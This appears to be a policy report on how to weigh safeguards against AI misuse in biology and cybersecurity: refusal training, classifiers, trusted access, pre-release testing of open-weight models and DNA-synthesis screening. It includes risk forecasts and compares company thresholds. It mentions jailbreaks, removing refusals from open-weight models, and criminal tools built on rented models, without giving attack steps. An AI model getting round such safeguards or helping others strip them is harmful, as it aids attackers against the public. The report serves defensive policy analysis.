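The first step is to describe the actor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, profiles actors by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to fix this profile before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial plan. Developers then couldn't pick an attacker to suit the results.

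The harm has to be specific too. The *Threat Modeling* page from GovAI, an AI policy research group, summarises a report on attacks against the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A safeguard that reduces password theft may do nothing to prevent such an attack.

The second step is to work out which of the three parts the actor needs from AI. Novices usually need raw capability, and people short of staff or time usually need scaffolding. Both groups also need a willing model, but a refusal only matters if they can't find a willing one elsewhere, so the third step is to list the alternatives. Zhang's attributes help here too, because money and infrastructure largely determine who can run a big open-weight model.

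The last step is to compare the harm prevented with the cost to legitimate users. To use invented numbers, suppose a filter wrongly blocks 50,000 requests a year and each block wastes $10 of someone's time, costing $500,000 in total. If the filter guards against an epidemic that would do $1 trillion in damage, it pays for itself by lowering the annual probability of that epidemic by one in two million. If it guards against frauds that cost $10,000 each, it has to prevent 50 a year, not counting those that fraudsters commit with another model instead.

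This is why a developer can justify a stricter filter for biology than for fraud, even though fraud is far more common. But $10 understates the loss for some users, such as a vaccine researcher who abandons a project after repeated refusals. The public might also lose much more than that.

### Four cases

| Actor | What AI would add | Alternatives | Put first | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice seeking biological help from a hosted model | Knowledge, help with mistakes | Weaker hosted models, altered open-weight models | Classifiers, on top of refusal training | High that they withhold help, low on harm prevented |
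| Trained scientist doing dual-use work | Speed, specialist analysis | Colleagues, papers, other models | Trusted access | Low |
| Low-skilled cyber criminal | Skill and labour | Criminal services, altered open-weight models | Monitoring and bans | Moderate |
| Group able to run open-weight models | Speed and volume | Its own altered copy | Tests and capability limits before release | High that refusals fail, moderate on the remedy |

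Novices are the least able to run or alter a model themselves, so they depend most on whether a hosted model will help them. Classifiers stop far more jailbreaks than refusal training alone. It is unclear how much harm the blocked help would have caused, since Active Site's novices gained little in the laboratory even without classifiers. DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the order and the customer's identity, is a good second measure because it can stop a novice whichever model they used.

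A trained scientist already has much of the knowledge that a filter would withhold. Trusted access lets the provider judge a user's purpose by evidence from outside the conversation, such as an employer's confirmation of the work. It would not stop an insider with real credentials and a harmful purpose. None of the laboratory trials tested how much AI helps skilled biologists, so this ranking rests more on argument than on data.

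The security company ThreatDown traced some of the most active AI tools sold to low-skilled criminals and found that they run on models rented from mainstream providers. A provider that identifies the account behind such a tool can cut off all the tool's customers at once, which achieves far more than refusing one phishing email. The seller can still open another account or switch models, and in July 2026 ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as having no guardrails. Withholding the strongest models adds some protection against network break-ins but almost none against phishing, which older models already do well.

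Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer affect a group that runs its own altered copy. Before release, it can test the model with its refusals removed and withhold the weights if the model is too dangerous. This test helps only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result. If an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another achieves little, and defences outside AI should come first.

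### What forecasters expect from biological safeguards

The most direct attempt to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the annual probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The table gives the experts' median answers.

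| Scenario | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85, or about 89% of the added risk. The 89% comes from comparing medians, so it may not match any individual expert's view.

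The experts assumed that developers had to keep the weights of frontier models closed, that companies protected the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure reflects all these safeguards together, so neither it nor the 89% shows how much refusal training contributes by itself. The 0.4% also applies to stricter conditions than today's, because companies still publish the weights of strong models.

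Most of the experts expected AI to match the top team in the virology scenario only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts were right about the consequences, the annual risk should then have been rising towards 1.5%. But Active Site's trial that summer found little practical uplift. The experts seem to have overestimated both how long AI would take to match the team and how much doing so would help a novice.

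Later forecasts support this reading. Parry and colleagues asked about a similar outbreak and got the same median of 0.3%. After the forecasters learned the trial's result, the median among the 65 who answered again fell to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The two surveys also produced similar estimates for a much larger effect, with the later group putting the risk at 1.3% if half of the participants in such a trial succeeded.

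Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That survey also counted laboratory accidents as "human-caused", and a model can't prevent those by refusing to help terrorists. These forecasts are a reason to take both kinds of safeguard seriously, but they are too uncertain to show that one deserves more money than the other.

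### Models of cyber misuse

Cybercrime is common enough that risk models can start from real losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage. The increase came from more attackers in some models and from a higher chance of success or greater losses per attack in others, which suggests that a safeguard aimed at only one of these factors would miss much of the added risk.

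The estimates behind the models are weak. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and a language model playing five invented experts supplied the estimates for the rest. When the language model also assessed the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were close to the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans expected much larger increases in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

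The nine models also assume that attackers can use AI without restriction, so they can't be used to rank refusals against other safeguards. The paper suggests multiplying their estimates by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That would work if the probability covered every sufficiently capable AI model, but a probability for only one company's model would leave out attackers who switch to another.

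A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this approach, doubted that multiplying such factors is more informative than asking experts for the total damage. The commenter's reasons were that attacks might soar once they become profitable, and that victims might spend more on defence once they start losing money. This is a fair objection to the nine models, which don't include defenders' reactions. But an expert who gives only a total also has to guess at these reactions, and because the guesses aren't stated separately, nobody can see which one was wrong.

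*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does compare safeguards. It estimates how much yearly damage a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add under different kinds of release:

| Release | Exposure compared with public access | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 times | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the provider | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
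| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Filters appear to prevent 42% of the damage and trusted access more than 99%, but this ranking is an assumption that went into the model, because the middle column consists of the paper's guesses. The paper acknowledges this and calls the figures targets for an audit.

A larger problem is that most of the damage doesn't depend on the new model. By the paper's calculation, an older model that can't complete a simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion in damage, mainly through phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware. Restricting the strongest model would therefore prevent at most about $18 billion of the $67.9 billion, as long as criminals can still use older models.

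Defences also matter a great deal in this model. If victims' own use of AI blocked three-quarters of the added damage from common crimes, the total for public access would fall to $30.7 billion, a bigger reduction than the filters achieve. The three-quarters figure is again an assumption that nobody has measured.

Nobody can check these estimates against total losses either, because total losses are too uncertain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With that much uncertainty, nobody could detect an extra $68 billion in losses, or the effect of a safeguard that prevented them. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking narrower signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in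 how many people fraud operations hire.

Malware that spreads by itself and destroys data is a rarer but larger harm, and it gives a stronger case for limiting advanced capabilities. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) reports a pilot survey in which experts and forecasters considered what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite attack code. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In that study, "willingness" refers to the attackers' motives, so its figures can't be used for this report's willingness term, which applies to models.

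### The case for each approach

One argument for stronger refusals and filters is that providers can update them within days or weeks, and the newest classifiers wrongly block very few ordinary requests. They also stop everyone who would give up after a refusal, a group that never appears in incident reports. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly combine several layers of safeguards, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Strengthening refusals and filters makes most sense for hosted models that are much more capable than any model a refused user could switch to.

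Restricting the strongest models gives defenders time, and there is now some evidence of how they use it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American companies access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work but withheld it from the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The companies with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

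The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. Much of this drop came from the rise in disclosures. If disclosures double and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share halves. Mosk found no change in the number exploited. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks fell or whether users installed the repairs.

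The programme may have helped some companies outside it. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched only the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Mosk still expects the restriction to leave firms in some countries less secure than firms in others.

The simplest argument for testing open-weight models before release is that nobody can take the weights back. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If so, a bad result is a strong reason to withhold the weights, while a good result is only a weak reason to publish them. The best counterargument is that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later, and that defenders and researchers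 lose the benefits of open weights in the meantime. The argument for testing is strongest when the model would be the most capable open one in a dangerous field.

Defences outside AI work whichever model an attacker uses, including an altered one, and also work against attackers who use no AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues for examining the whole chain that leads to biological harm, including materials, skills and laboratories, and not only the information a model can provide. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two choke points in that chain.

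Leaving dangerous data out of training and screening DNA orders both have gaps. CSIS notes that users have retrained Evo, a biological design model, on viral data that its developers had deliberately left out. It also expects screening against lists of known dangerous sequences to miss future threats designed with AI. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the United States make screening universal and require suppliers to check customers' identities and report anyone who fails. Identity checks could allow a supplier to turn away a suspicious buyer even if the lists missed the sequence.

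In computer security, defence outside the model consists mostly of fixing software flaws faster. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every user of business software to strengthen its defences within months, with the US government helping to decide which flaws to fix first. The Bank for International Settlements' *A Mythos moment?* (2026) also calls for rapid use of frontier models to find and fix flaws, but warns that costs may favour attackers. That warning matters most for small organisations, which may not have anyone to install the fixes. Even so, faster repair is probably the best use of additional money against common cybercrime, because it still works after open-weight models catch up. In biology, filters and screening complement each other better, since each can stop people the other misses.

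### What companies do when a model crosses a threshold

Most large developers have published a framework that says which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared three of them in July 2026:

| Company | Biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training. A higher level covers novel weapons | None |
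| Google DeepMind | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices with known threats. A higher level covers novel ones | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A higher level covers attacks on hardened targets |

OpenAI's baseline for biological help is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline for cyber help is a world without generative AI. Both leave out the open-weight models a person could use today, so comparisons with them cannot show how much harm one company's safeguards prevent.

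According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), a model below the lower biological threshold is trained to avoid harmful answers, and people can report vulnerabilities. Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic adds real-time classifiers, pays outsiders to attack them, fixes the jailbreaks it finds, vets users who need an exemption, and protects the weights against theft. These safeguards suit the threat from novices well. For novel weapons, where the main concern is expert teams, the report listed only continued monitoring of capabilities, because Anthropic judged that its best model at the time couldn't help such teams enough to justify more.

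The report also estimates both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to everyone else's and what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. This handles displacement well, since a company can't excuse weak safeguards simply by pointing to its competitors. But the results are phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which don't show how much any one safeguard contributed.

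Thresholds don't reliably determine which safeguards a company uses. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its lower biological threshold without definite evidence that it had. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its own lower threshold. Taking precautions under that uncertainty is reasonable, but in practice companies apply safeguards based on their own judgement rather than a test score.

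The clearest mismatch is in cyber. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as crossing its lower cyber threshold, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anthropic had dropped its undefined cyber category two months earlier, so Claude Mythos Preview crossed no threshold, yet Anthropic did not release it to the public. Zhang seems to be wrong to cite the Mythos decision as an example of a threshold being applied. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than OpenAI's, but no published rule required the company to impose or keep it.

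Some companies have tried to make their cyber thresholds measurable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that the AI company Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, while Meta referred to flaws that would take an expert team at least a month to find. An early OpenAI draft used a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later removed that threshold. These numbers are easier to check than "significant help", but they measure different things, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

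*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead proposes a common minimum, under which companies would need stronger safeguards once a model could complete a standard simulated network attack with a fixed budget and number of attempts. The lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate would have to be above zero. This rule is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't, because a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25% under the paper's method. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten, but the paper doesn't set a specific figure because companies could dispute it. The best models have since solved a much harder simulated network in every completed run, so the proposed minimum no longer distinguishes between the leading models.
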